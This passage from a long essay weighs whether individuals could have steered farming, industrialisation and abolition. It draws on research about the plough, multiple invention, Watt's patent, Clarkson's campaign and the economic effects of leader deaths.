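If r is 1% a year, a population that starts at 1% of the maximum reaches 99% in about 920 years. If an invention then doubles the amount of food the land can produce, the population reaches 99% of the new maximum in about 460 years. Even 10,000 people would fill Europe, Asia and Africa in about 1,400 years. The 1% rate applies to people with room to spare, so it is consistent with the much lower average growth of the farming era, when land was usually close to full.

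The model was meant to rebut the idea that farming had to wait for a long, slow build-up of population. It also suggests that a local refusal to farm would have achieved little. If one valley's elders had kept their people foraging while the next valley farmed, the farmers could have run short of land within a thousand years, perhaps much sooner. A thousand years is many lifetimes, but it is short compared with the 12,000 years since farming began.

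But the phrase "in the long run" makes the argument hard to refute, because any society that did not farm can count as one that had not farmed yet.

### People who refused or gave up farming

Some of these societies, including those in California and Australia, still did not farm when Europeans arrived, even though much of their land suited it. Native Californians came to depend heavily on acorns instead. Maize growers in the deserts to their east used irrigation methods that would have worked in California with only modest changes, but maize never spread there.

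By 11,000 years ago, the Jomon people of Japan lived in settled villages, ate a lot of plant food and made large amounts of pottery, all of which archaeologists often associate with farming. Yet their first clearly domesticated plants date from only about 3,000 years ago, so they had lived this way for some 8,000 years, which is longer than written records have existed.

A few societies started farming and then stopped. Farmers spread into parts of the Great Basin, in the western United States, about a thousand years ago, but foraging soon replaced farming there. Something similar happened in southern Sweden. Polynesian farmers who settled Hawaii and New Zealand relied substantially on foraging for a few centuries, while their populations were still small.

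Some of these may have been free choices, but Richerson and colleagues, who report all of these cases, list many possible reasons for delay, including disease, geography and a lack of suitable wild plants. They also list customs and beliefs, which a persuasive person might have influenced. Archaeology rarely shows which reason was decisive. They also found that reversals were rare, and that societies without farming usually held out only until farmers came from elsewhere. Rice farming reached Japan from the mainland about 2,500 years ago, and Europeans later took over California and Australia.

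Even if farming was unavoidable, people would not all have had to live the same way. In the Near East people settled down before they farmed, while in Mexico and Central America they added crops to a mobile life and kept moving for a long time. They were growing squash about 4,000 years before maize and beans began to turn them into full-time farmers. Someone who could not have prevented farming might therefore still have had some influence over the kind of society that farmed.

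### The plough and its long effects

How people farmed may have affected their descendants for a very long time. The economist Ester Boserup suggested in 1970 that ploughing made men and women less equal. Handling a plough takes more upper-body strength than using a hoe and is harder to combine with looking after children, so men did more of the fieldwork where people ploughed. Boserup thought people in these societies came to see the home as a woman's natural place and continued to think so after they had stopped farming.

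Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested this idea in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*. They used a database that records whether each of 1,265 ethnic groups used the plough before it industrialised. They matched these groups to the languages people speak today to estimate what share of each country's population had plough-using ancestors. They then compared countries, allowing for differences in income, climate and several features of the ancestral societies.

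Across 165 countries, an average of about 51% of women were in the labour force in 2000. The share was 12.4 percentage points lower where everyone had plough-using ancestors than where nobody did. Women also owned fewer firms and held fewer seats in parliament where more people had plough-using ancestors.

Comparisons between countries can pick up other differences, so results within countries matter. When Alesina and colleagues compared districts of the same country in one international survey, the link between plough heritage and women's employment almost disappeared, although people in districts with a plough heritage still held less equal views about women. They suspected that the survey was too crude, because it recorded where people lived but not their ethnic group. Census data from eight countries did record ethnicity, and showed an employment gap of 4 percentage points between women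 with and without a plough heritage in the same district. The effect on employment therefore looks real but much smaller than the headline figure.

Societies with less equal gender roles could also have been more likely to adopt the plough in the first place. To check, researchers looked at which crops the land suited, because the plough helps much more with wheat, barley and rye than with sorghum and millet. Groups whose land favoured the crops that benefit more were more likely to have used the plough, and their descendants have less equal views about gender today. The pattern also appears among the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States, who grew up under the same laws as their neighbours, so families probably pass on some of these views.

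This is decent evidence that the form of farming had lasting effects, but weaker evidence that anyone could have chosen a different form. If soil and crops largely determined who ploughed, a farmer on good wheat land who refused to plough would have had to accept more work or less food.

The plough's effects on women's work were not permanent either. Among American women aged 35 to 44, the share in the labour force rose from 25% in 1950 to 46% in 1970, a larger change than the whole gap between plough and non-plough countries. Alesina and colleagues warned against concluding that only history matters.

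Foresight would have been the hardest part. A woman whose village was about to adopt the plough, and who wanted her distant descendants to be free to work as they liked, would have had to predict that the new tool would take women out of the fields, that people would come to think this was natural, and that they would still think so when most jobs no longer needed strong arms. Economists found the link between the plough and these attitudes only by looking back at more than a thousand societies, and they still get different answers from different data. With only her own village to observe and no examples to learn from, the woman would have had little reason to connect the plough with her descendants' freedom, even if the elders had let her decide.

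## Whether inventors determined when and where industry arose

Industry, unlike farming, had only one origin, but different people often invented the same machine independently. If most great inventors had a rival close behind, losing any one of them would have changed little, and Garfinkel's Englishman of 1780 could not have changed much by becoming an inventor.

### Several inventors of the same thing

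Multiple invention occurs when several people independently make the same invention at about the same time. In a famous case, Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before his competitor Elisha Gray, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025). Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented electric light bulbs in 1880, and *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history of Edison's bulb that lists 23 earlier inventors.

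The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected 148 cases of parallel invention or discovery in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). They searched biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901, according to the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010). They found five men with claims to have invented the steamboat and at least six who said they had been the first to run a railway on electricity. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place. On this view, once railways and electric motors existed, somebody was going to combine them. They also thought that nobody could know in advance which inventions would come. If that is right, people's foresight is limited as well as their power.

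The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his claim that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple, and that discoveries made only once are the unusual ones. Part of his evidence was that the chemist Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished, and other people later made them without knowing of his work. Merton still thought that genius mattered. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he argued that one genius does the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them. On this view, a genius's early death delays many discoveries but doesn't prevent them.

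### What the lists leave out

A long list of multiple inventions is weaker evidence than it looks. *Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports critics' complaint that some cases fit the pattern much better than others. For example, the steamboat had at least five inventors if the term covers any boat that moves by steam, but most of them were near-misses if the boat has to make money carrying passengers, and we can't assume that one of them would soon have succeeded. Even close matches vary. Michaël Bikard, who searches scientific papers for "idea twins", told INSEAD Knowledge that some twins are more identical than others.

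The lists also omit every invention that only one person made. Ogburn and Thomas's 148 cases, drawn from nearly five centuries, could include most of the inventions that mattered or only a tiny fraction of them. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, brings together studies that also count unique discoveries. When Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, about 2.5% of projects would be beaten by the time they were finished. Hill and Stein found that 2.9% of protein structures had been worked out independently by more than one team. Formal disputes over who had invented something first affected only about 0.02% of US patents.

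Clancy used these rates to estimate how long it would take for someone else to publish an idea that a scientist drops. If there is a 2–3% chance of this happening each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will publish the idea within twenty years.

That calculation treats all ideas alike, but more people work on important ones. Protein structures found by several teams averaged 26 citations in their first five years, against 17 for the others. If the annual chance of rediscovery is 10%, the chance that nobody has rediscovered an idea after twenty years falls to 12%. Clancy therefore thinks that other people would soon make most discoveries whose importance is clear in advance if the original discoverers had not. He is much less confident about discoveries whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

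The Cold War allows a rough check, since Soviet and American mathematicians worked for decades in partial isolation. Each side made discoveries that the other did not. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such problems.

Merton also pointed out that we know who made a discovery, but usually not how many people tried and failed. He warned that if funders paid only one team to work on each problem, a discovery might stop being inevitable, at least for a time. So "inevitable" means "very likely if enough people try". In the 18th century everyone could see that cheaper power and cheaper thread would be valuable. That makes it likely that somebody would have found ways to produce them, but it is much weaker evidence of when.

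### From Savery's pump to Watt's engine

The steam engine is a good test because several people contributed to it, and for each we can ask how close anyone else was to making the same contribution.

In the 1670s the French inventor Denis Papin built a sealed vessel that held steam at high pressure, and in 1690 he described how condensing steam could move a piston. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump without a piston in 1698. The pump filled a vessel with steam, then condensed the steam by cooling the outside of the vessel with cold water. This created a partial vacuum that drew water up from below, and fresh steam then pushed the water higher. But the vacuum could lift water only a short distance, and high-pressure steam tended to burst the joints.

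Newcomen's engine of 1712 avoided the dangerous pressure. *The Steamboat* explains that steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the weight of the atmosphere drove the piston down. By 1725 people were also using these engines to raise water onto waterwheels, which drove machinery. Papin's idea was in print and Savery's pump was on sale, so it seems likely that someone else would have built such an engine within a few decades.

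James Watt's improvement is harder to call inevitable. Newcomen's engine cooled its cylinder on every stroke, and much of the next charge of steam went into reheating the metal. In 1765 Watt, an instrument maker in Glasgow, realised that the steam could condense in a separate vessel, which could stay cold while the cylinder stayed hot. The engine would then burn far less coal. Newcomen engines had mattered mostly at coal mines, where fuel was cheap. *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?* credits the separate condenser with making steam useful in many other industries.

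Mine owners had paid to run Newcomen engines for half a century before Watt thought of the separate condenser, and no one else seems to have built a successful one in that time. It seems unlikely, then, that a rival was about to do so. Steam engines would still have improved without him. The engineer John Smeaton roughly doubled the efficiency of Newcomen's design in the 1770s by proportioning its parts better. High-pressure steam engines can work without a condenser, so later engineers might have bypassed Watt's idea.

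Watt could not have built his engine alone either. It needed a more accurate cylinder than Newcomen's did, and he and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, sold their first engines only after the ironmaster John Wilkinson had learned to bore one.

### Did Watt's patent hold steam back?

Watt patented the condenser in 1769. The patent would normally have lasted fourteen years, but in 1775 Parliament extended it to 1800. The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine think this did great harm. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Steam Engine Time Delay*, they describe Watt as one of many clever inventors improving steam power. They argue that his competitors held back their own improvements until the patent expired. Organizations and Markets' *Intellectual Steam* (2010) reports their conclusion that Boulton and Watt delayed the industrial revolution "by a couple of decades".

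Mises Daily, which argues that Watt's patent held back improvements to the steam engine, reports that fuel efficiency changed little under the patent but rose about fivefold between 1810 and 1835. That rise began ten years after the patent expired, which fits poorly with the idea that rivals already had improvements ready.

Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, agree that high-pressure engines developed only after 1800, but they attribute the delay to causes other than Watt's patent, including a widespread belief that such engines were too dangerous. They argue that the patent may even have helped by giving the engineer Richard Trevithick a reason to develop an engine that did not infringe it. New archival work in *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?* also portrays Boulton and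 Watt as reluctant to sue and ultimately willing to license their technology.

If the patent did delay steam by twenty years, it probably delayed industrialisation as a whole by less, because early cotton mills mostly ran on water power and steam did little for the wider economy before 1830. The members of Parliament who voted on the patent in 1775 had far less evidence for judging its effect than economists have today, and economists still disagree about whether it sped steam up or slowed it down.

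### Cotton spinning

Cotton was the first industry to mechanise on a large scale. Historians often name two inventions from the 1760s as decisive. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny let one worker spin several threads at once, and Richard Arkwright's water frame spun with rollers and needed more power than a person could supply. Samuel Crompton later combined features of earlier machines in his spinning mule. *The Function of Socialization in Social Evolution* points out that most of the great textile inventors of the century worked in the trade, and describes Hargreaves as a poor weaver.

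The first machines were simple and many people spun or wove for a living, so many people could have invented them. Lewis Paul and John Wyatt patented a way of spinning with rollers in 1738, although their mills failed. Nicholas Crafts (1975), in *Industrial Revolution in England and France*, notes that French inventors came very close to the spinning jenny at least twice in the 1740s and 1750s. Hargreaves, who invented the jenny, therefore looks easier to replace than Watt.

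However, strong demand did not guarantee quick results. Crafts quotes another historian's account of British forgemasters who began looking in the 1730s for a way to make wrought iron with coal instead of charcoal. Although they put a lot of money and effort into the search, it took them half a century.

### Why Britain came first

If inventors were mostly replaceable, something else has to explain why industry began in Britain. Robert Allen's explanation is that British wages were high by international standards and coal was cheap, so machines that saved labour by burning fuel paid for themselves there and often nowhere else. Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine costs £15 a year to own and run and replaces one worker. It saves money if that worker earns £20 a year but loses money if he earns £12. In his *Keynes Lecture in Economics*, Allen treats research and development as a business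 activity that became more common in the 18th century, and he doubts explanations that rest on geography or culture.

On Allen's account, individual inventors had little influence over where industry began. Even a brilliant labour-saving machine would have had few customers in France, where wages were lower. If a British inventor had given up, the profitable opportunity would have remained for somebody else. No individual could have chosen to raise wages across a whole country.

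Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, puts more weight on knowledge and skill. Britain had a culture of valuing and sharing practical knowledge, and many craftsmen who could turn a design into a working machine. Mokyr (2021) identifies apprenticeship as the main source of their superior skill. Wilkinson's help with Watt's cylinder is an example of what such craftsmen contributed.

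Under this explanation, individuals could have had somewhat more influence. A rich person could have paid for apprenticeships. The philosopher Francis Bacon had argued in the early 1600s that knowledge of nature should improve human life, so he at least intended something like what happened. But a few more apprentices would hardly have changed the country's stock of skills, which took a very long time to build. *The Wheels of Change* (2024), a study of England's highly skilled wrights in the early 18th century, traces their origins to the medieval economy.

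*The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023) tests several of these explanations statistically, by examining which features of English counties predicted how much they industrialised between the 1760s and the 1830s. An earlier version of the paper measured the growth of the textile industry in 41 counties. Low initial wages combined with strong mechanical skills predicted growth well. Literacy, banks and closeness to coal explained little.

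The result favours the view of Mokyr, who co-wrote the paper, over Allen's. If expensive labour drove people to mechanise, one might expect the textile industry to have grown fastest where labour cost most. Allen could reply that even the cheaper counties had high wages by foreign standards. A comparison within England can't settle that, because it doesn't directly show why England industrialised before France. It also covers seventy years of growth, during which most manufacturers were adopting machines that other people had invented. So it is better evidence about where industry became established than about who would have invented the machines.

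Morgan Kelly (2015) reports some similar evidence from France. Across 85 departments in the late 1820s, the best predictor of industrial employment was people's physical and mental capability, as judged by their height. Access to water power also mattered.

### Could France have come first?

In a 1977 article, Crafts suggested that the search for Britain's special advantage might be a mistake. He argued that inventions come out of an uncertain search. Economic conditions affect how many people search and how hard, but chance affects who succeeds first. We have only one industrial revolution to observe, so we can't infer from Britain's success that Britain had the better odds. Crafts compared Britain's success to a football match in which Walsall, a small club, beat the powerful Arsenal 2–0, a result that doesn't prove Walsall was the better team.

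France was at least a serious competitor to Britain. Crafts reproduced estimates that French industrial output grew more than fourfold between 1700 and 1780 while British output roughly doubled, and that income per person rose by nearly the same proportion in both countries. France also granted more patents than England in the first half of the eighteenth century. These estimates are old and rough, and some favour Britain. For example, British manufacturers used about 1.1 million pounds of cotton in 1700 and French manufacturers used 0.5 million, so Britain may have started with more people who had reason to improve cotton spinning.

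Chance could have decided where industry began even if it was almost certain to begin somewhere. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in each year after 1700 England had a 2% chance of making the decisive inventions and France had a 1.5% chance. There would be a 97% chance that at least one of them succeeded by 1800, but England would be first only about 57% of the time and France about 42%, with an occasional tie. The date would also vary a great deal, with a 10% chance that neither country succeeded within 65 years.

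The first decisive invention makes the next ones more likely, so early luck could have grown into a large lead. Crafts therefore did not accept Britain's large lead in 1790 as proof that it had been ahead in 1740. He did not accept France's slower progress afterwards as proof either, because by then the French faced both war and established British competitors. He concluded that nobody had shown Britain to be the more likely winner, and the later evidence from English counties does not show it either. He did not claim that Britain's success was pure luck or that France had been more likely to win.

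### What inventors could and could not have changed

It is very unlikely that any single inventor decided whether industry arose, because many people in at least two countries were working on the same problems and there was usually more than one way to solve them. This judgement applies to European conditions in the 18th century. If those conditions arose by chance, industry might have come much later or not at all, but no inventor could have created them.

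Inventors had more effect on when industry arose. Without Watt, efficient steam power might have come years or decades later. The long search for a way to make wrought iron with coal shows that even a determined effort could take most of a working life to succeed. But the effects of such a delay would probably have faded over the centuries.

Where industry began is the most open of the three questions. Skills and prices probably gave Britain some advantage, but if Crafts is right, slightly better luck for a French inventor in the 1750s might have given France the lead. The early industrial powers went on to conquer much of the world, so a French lead could have had very large and lasting consequences.

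An outcome can be contingent, meaning that it could easily have gone another way, without anyone being able to steer it. If I toss a coin to decide who pays for dinner, my toss determines the result, but I can't use it to make you pay. Hargreaves may have helped determine which country industrialised first, but as far as we know he was trying to spin more thread. His influence therefore doesn't show that individuals had a great deal of leverage over where industry began.

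Deliberate influence was possible in principle. If a rich patron in Paris had paid enough people to work on spinning to double France's annual chance to 3%, France would have come first about 60% of the time in the model above. But he would have had to know to fund cotton spinning rather than silk, clocks or porcelain, and he would have needed some reason to think that the world of 2000 would be better off if France came first.

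## Whether campaigners and rulers changed what industrialisation became

Hargreaves had no say in who would own the spinning mills or who would pick the cotton for them. Other people in the same decades tried to settle such questions, and some seem to have succeeded. If they did, the historical premise is wrong, even though nobody could have stopped the machines. The abolition of slavery in the British Empire is the best test case, because campaigners set out to achieve it and slavery is now illegal in every country.

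### How the campaign against the slave trade began

For most of the 18th century, Britons who thought about the slave trade at all assumed it could not be changed, as Wyman-McCarthy (2023) recounts in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*. In 1787 a small group in London founded a society to abolish it. Within a few years, petitions were reaching Parliament from all over the country, and people were refusing to buy slave-grown sugar. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833.

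The historian Christopher Leslie Brown thinks that nobody in 1750 had good reason to expect this. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, he called the changes of the 19th century "very unlikely". Slavery had been normal throughout recorded history. Enslaved people had always resisted it, but no movement had tried to abolish it everywhere. Earlier critics had attacked particular practices. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas, for example, disputed the Spanish crown's right to enslave the people it had conquered.

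Many people already felt that slavery was wrong. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, compares them to people today who think killing animals for food is cruel but eat meat anyway. He argues that the American Revolution made the issue of slavery politically useful. American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery, and the British blamed American planters. Neither side did much about it at first, but each had publicly called it shameful. When Britain lost the war, some of its elite began to wonder what else was wrong with the empire. Quakers and evangelical Christians, who wanted moral reform for their own reasons, found that opposing the slave trade served those purposes too.

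MacAskill relied heavily on Brown's research in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), but Wyman-McCarthy points out that Brown stresses how unusual the moment was, while MacAskill stresses what activists chose to do with it. Only MacAskill's point bears directly on leverage. No abolitionist could have arranged the American Revolution, so if the war was the main cause of abolition, the outcome depended more on chance than on what activists did.

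MacAskill's favourite activist is Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who had seen slavery in Barbados and spent 27 years haranguing the Quakers of Pennsylvania about it. At their yearly meeting in 1738, he ran a sword through a book where he had hidden a bladder of red juice, splashing the people near him with what looked like blood. The Philadelphia Quakers began to discipline members who bought and sold slaves in 1758, the year before he died. MacAskill is fairly cautious about how much this proves, saying in remarks quoted in *Reclaiming Moral Capital* that abolition "at least arguably, was significantly contingent".

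Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that MacAskill credits moral persuasion for abolition that revolution, war and payments to slaveholders achieved. He notes that MacAskill's book never mentions Abraham Lincoln or Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution that ended slavery in Haiti. This is a fair criticism of MacAskill's history, but it gives little support to the view that individuals were powerless, since Louverture and Lincoln were individuals too.

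Brown thinks the most important individual was Thomas Clarkson. Clarkson was the first person to think that there should be a national public movement against the British slave trade, and he worked on almost nothing else until 1807. Brown had begun his research determined not to write about heroes, and other scholars had already described the leaders as catching up with a surge of public feeling. He changed his mind because, as he told 80,000 Hours, movements "start with particular actors doing particular things". Brown thinks Britain might still have had an antislavery movement if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six. He thinks it would have looked different, but nobody can say how different.

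Once the movement existed, success became much more likely. For nearly fifty years Britain always had an antislavery lobby waiting for a government it could work with. One came in 1806, when the prime minister, William Pitt, died and a ministry that lasted only about a year took over. Another chance came after the Reform Act of 1832 extended the vote and weakened the slaveholders' allies in Parliament. According to Brown, neither change had much to do with slavery. If the campaigners had missed both chances, they would presumably have used a later one, so individuals probably mattered most at the very beginning, when hardly anyone could tell that a movement was starting.

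### Was slavery ending anyway?

The main alternative to this story comes from the historian Eric Williams. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), he argued that profits from slavery had helped pay for Britain's industrial revolution. In his account, Britain gave slavery up when it stopped being useful, because the West Indian colonies were losing money and the new manufacturers preferred free trade to protecting expensive colonial sugar. If Williams was right, the abolitionists were campaigning for a change that Britain's economic interests already favoured.

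Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, replied that British slavery was at the height of its potential when Parliament abolished the slave trade. He coined the title word to describe the damage Britain did to its own economic interests, and he argued that a mobilised public had forced abolition.

The dispute was still going in 2012, when the economic historian Barbara Solow defended Williams in a letter to The New York Review of Books. She cited research by David Beck Ryden, who found that London warehouses were full of sugar the planters could not sell because it cost them more to grow than it cost their foreign competitors. The planters were asking Parliament for subsidies. The historian David Brion Davis replied that even Ryden said the crisis began only in the late 1790s. He also cited Drescher's argument that Ryden had often overlooked how war with France disrupted exports. In 1806 and 1807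 Britain was supplying a larger share of the Atlantic market's sugar and coffee than ever before.

Davis has the stronger argument here, and most specialists agree with him that the slave colonies were not in terminal decline. Brown knows of no slaveholding society in the Americas that gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. Some did worse than others (Barbados became less profitable after 1807), but their slaveholders still didn't give up slavery voluntarily.

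This evidence also weakens Erdil's argument that industrial economies made forced labour inefficient. Davis pointed out that enslaved people worked in mines and factories and in Cuba's steam-powered sugar mills. Even if machines had eventually replaced field labour, owners could still have used enslaved people as servants, soldiers and officials, and for sex. Brown thinks slavery could have lasted well into the 20th century, though this is an informed guess and leaves open whether it would have lasted until today.

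Economics may still have mattered, because the first country to industrialise was also the one where opposition to slavery became a mass movement, at about the same time. Solow's letter suggests that many of the campaign's supporters came from classes that industry was creating, who had no vote and wanted to show their strength, and that opposing slavery gave them a respectable cause. Brown rejects the idea that growing wealth by itself turns people against slavery, but he said that anyone making an economic case should look at a similar group, the people who were rich enough to take part in politics but not rich enough to own slaves. He also thinks historians have more to discover about the connection. If industry did create an audience for antislavery, some campaign might eventually have found it even without Clarkson.

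### What the abolitionists foresaw and what lasted

So the movement as a whole probably made a large difference, at least to when slavery ended. The act of 1833 applied to roughly 800,000 enslaved people, and if it had come ten years later, they and their children would have spent up to ten more years in slavery. It is far less clear how much credit any one campaigner deserves.

Clarkson could foresee the effects of his work much better than someone paying engineers to improve the steam engine could. He didn't need to know what the world of 2000 would be like to judge that people would be better off free. Most of his colleagues wrongly expected slavery to die out once the slave trade stopped. When it didn't, they campaigned for a register of slaves, then for rules requiring gentler treatment, and eventually for immediate freedom. European governments later used the suppression of slavery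 as an excuse for conquering much of Africa. But these mistakes and abuses don't cast doubt on whether abolition itself was an improvement.

The effect has also outlived Britain's dominance. Twentieth-century governments built vast systems of forced labour, and some people still hold others in slavery, but now illegally. Much of this persistence came from British power. After 1815 Britain used its navy and diplomats to press other countries to give up the slave trade, and Brown believes that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. That is too strong as it stands, since the revolution in Haiti began in 1791. Still, by winning over the leading industrial power, the campaign reached much further than it would have in Denmark.

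The earlier formula shows how unusual this combination is. If, again using invented figures, Clarkson raised the chance of a lasting ban by 5 percentage points, he had a 90% chance of choosing the right direction, and the effect has a half-life of 500 years, then the effect remaining in 2000 would be about 0.03. That is more than a thousand times the figure for the Englishman of 1780.

But we picked Clarkson because he won. A fairer test would include everyone who campaigned in the 1780s and 1790s, and many of them failed. The London Corresponding Society, for example, wanted votes for all men. The government outlawed it in 1799, and Britain did not give all adult men the vote until 1918. Somebody choosing a cause in 1787 would have had trouble telling which campaigns would succeed.

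### Who gained from the machines

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that better machines do not automatically make workers better off. In their view, whether workers benefit depends on which machines people choose to develop and on whether workers have enough power to demand a share of the gains, and political choices partly determine both.

The British cotton industry shows why the kind of machine matters to workers. According to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, many people who lost work to spinning machines in the late 18th century moved into weaving, because yarn was suddenly cheap and plentiful. The power loom came about a generation later and did the work of 10 to 20 hand weavers. This time, the factories created few new jobs for the people it displaced. The average pay of cotton hand-loom weavers fell from 240 pence a week in 1806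 to less than 100 in 1820.

Workers responded by demanding political power. In 1819 about 60,000 people gathered in Manchester, which had no seat in Parliament, to call for reform. Cavalry charged the crowd and killed up to 18 of them in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. The government at first became more repressive, but the Reform Act of 1832 gave Manchester its seats, and the reformed Parliament passed a Factory Act in 1833, within days of abolishing slavery. The act kept children under nine out of most textile mills, limited the hours of older children, and appointed inspectors to enforce these rules. In the 1840s Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept food expensive.

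Individuals were prominent in efforts to reform industrial work. Richard Oastler, who had campaigned against colonial slavery, began opposing child labour in 1830 with a newspaper letter headed "Yorkshire Slavery". Acemoglu and Johnson argue that trade unions also mattered because they let workers bargain for a share of what the machines produced. Parliament banned unions in 1799 and lifted the ban in 1824.

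However, the timing fits this account only loosely. Real wages began to rise around the middle of the century, but most working men in the towns did not get the vote until 1867, and most unskilled workers had no union until the end of the 1880s. The Factory Act limited children's hours in textile mills, which can hardly explain why builders and railwaymen were earning more. Another cause, according to Kishtainy, is that new technology created more new kinds of work in the second half of the century, and employers needed people to do it.

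Acemoglu and Johnson can answer that this change in the technology was partly a result of choices. That may be true, but then it is hard to say what would count against their theory unless we can identify who chose and show that they could have chosen otherwise.

Acemoglu and Johnson's favourite example also shows how hard it was to foresee the effects of machinery. The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labour". He was wealthy and very well informed, and weavers' wages had already collapsed. Two years later he changed his mind and added a chapter on machinery to his main book. Acemoglu and Johnson rightly admire him for this. But if Ricardo could not see what power looms were doing to weavers while it was happening, an Englishman of 1780 had little hope of working out which machines to encourage. The factory laws worked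 because the people who wrote them were reacting to harm they could see.

### Breaking machines and banning their export

The Luddites were textile workers who tried to stop the machines, or at least keep them from spreading. They began smashing machines in Nottinghamshire in 1811, and the attacks soon spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire. Many of them objected to employers using machines to cut wages and make shoddy goods, not simply to the technology. They were well organised and seem to have won better pay from some employers for a while. The government sent thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and in January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men.

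By contemporary estimates, Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 100,000 twenty years later. A mill owner who gave in to the Luddites would have had to compete with others who hadn't, the same problem Garfinkel described for states. But the Luddites were also fighting the government. Their defeat shows how little workers could do without political power. A Parliament that sided with them might have got a different result, at least for a time.

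Britain's export bans are a clearer test, because the government was trying to control the spread of technology. From 1719 Parliament penalised skilled workers who took their trades abroad, and in 1774 it banned the export of machinery for making cotton and linen. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English spinning mill and memorised its machine designs, sailed for America. By the end of 1790 he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island. By about 1800 William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building machines for wool spinners in what is now Belgium. Parliament dropped the restrictions on workers in 1824 and those on machinery in 1843.

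The bans may have slowed the technology's spread abroad. Slater's machines started about twenty years after Arkwright's first water-powered mill, and the law may have caused some of that delay. But even with customs officers and a navy, Britain could not keep the technology secret, because thousands of workers knew how it worked.

Slater's main backer was Moses Brown, a Quaker who had freed his own slaves and campaigned against the slave trade. The American cotton mills that followed Slater's bought enormous amounts of slave-grown cotton. Despite his firm opposition to slavery, Brown helped to start an industry that made it more profitable.

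### What happens when a leader dies

We can't learn from stories like these how often individuals matter, since anyone can choose the stories. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) found a way to measure this for national leaders. Comparing economic growth under different leaders is unreliable, because a bad economy can bring a leader down. But when a leader dies of a heart attack or in a plane crash, the timing has nothing to do with the economy. So if growth changes unusually often after such deaths, the leaders must have been affecting it.

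They collected data on 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000 and found 57 usable deaths from illness or accident. For each one they compared average growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death itself. They then asked whether the change was large by that country's normal standards. A simplified version of their calculation is:

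θ² = (J − 1) × σ² / T

J compares how much growth changed around these deaths with how much it would normally change, so it is 1 if leaders make no difference. T is the number of years in each period (5), and σ is how much growth typically varies from year to year (about 6 percentage points). θ is the effect on annual growth of a leader who is one standard deviation better, roughly the gap between an average leader and one at the 84th percentile.

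J was 1.312, so θ² is 0.312 × 36 / 5, or about 2.25, and θ is about 1.5 percentage points a year. Growing that much faster for ten years would make an economy about 16% larger. The formula assumes that a leader's quality is unrelated to the successor's. If successors tend to resemble their predecessors, the true effect is larger.

As a check, Jones and Olken repeated the test on dates five or six years before the deaths, when they expected no effect, and found none. China is one of the dramatic cases. Its economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong, in the years with data, and by 5.9% a year afterwards.

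Jones and Olken found an effect of 2.1 points a year for autocrats and could detect none for leaders of democracies. The most likely reason is that fewer people can stop an autocrat. The effect was stronger among autocrats who ruled without political parties, and among those who ruled without a legislature. These groups are small, since there were only 57 deaths in total. Autocracies also differ from democracies in other ways, including how leaders get power and how easily others can remove them.

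Jones and Olken's second study, *Hit or Miss?* (2009), compared successful assassinations with failed attempts, because chance often decides which attempts succeed. In November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking. *Hit or Miss?* covered nearly 300 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, about a fifth of which killed their target. A country whose autocrat died was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year than one whose autocrat survived. On average the moves were sustained, which is some evidence that institutional changes persisted, whereas the first study had measured only a few years of growth.

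Together these studies refute the idea that only deeper economic forces matter and individuals never do. They are much weaker evidence about Britain in 1780. Most of the evidence comes from a later period, and the first study found no effect on average in the poorest countries, perhaps because their governments were too weak for a leader to change much. Eighteenth-century states were also poor and weak by modern standards. Britain also had a strong Parliament, so its rulers faced constraints more like those on the democratic leaders, for whom Jones and Olken found no effect. Neither study covers people like Clarkson, who held no office.

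The studies also don't show whether leaders get the effects they intend. Growth was as likely to fall as to rise after a leader's death, and the average change was close to zero. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to identify which leaders had been good for growth. They found that few had a statistically significant effect and that it is difficult to know who is good for growth. If this is hard for economists with decades of data, it must also have been hard for the leaders' own subjects when they chose whom to support.

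### How a defender of the premise can reply

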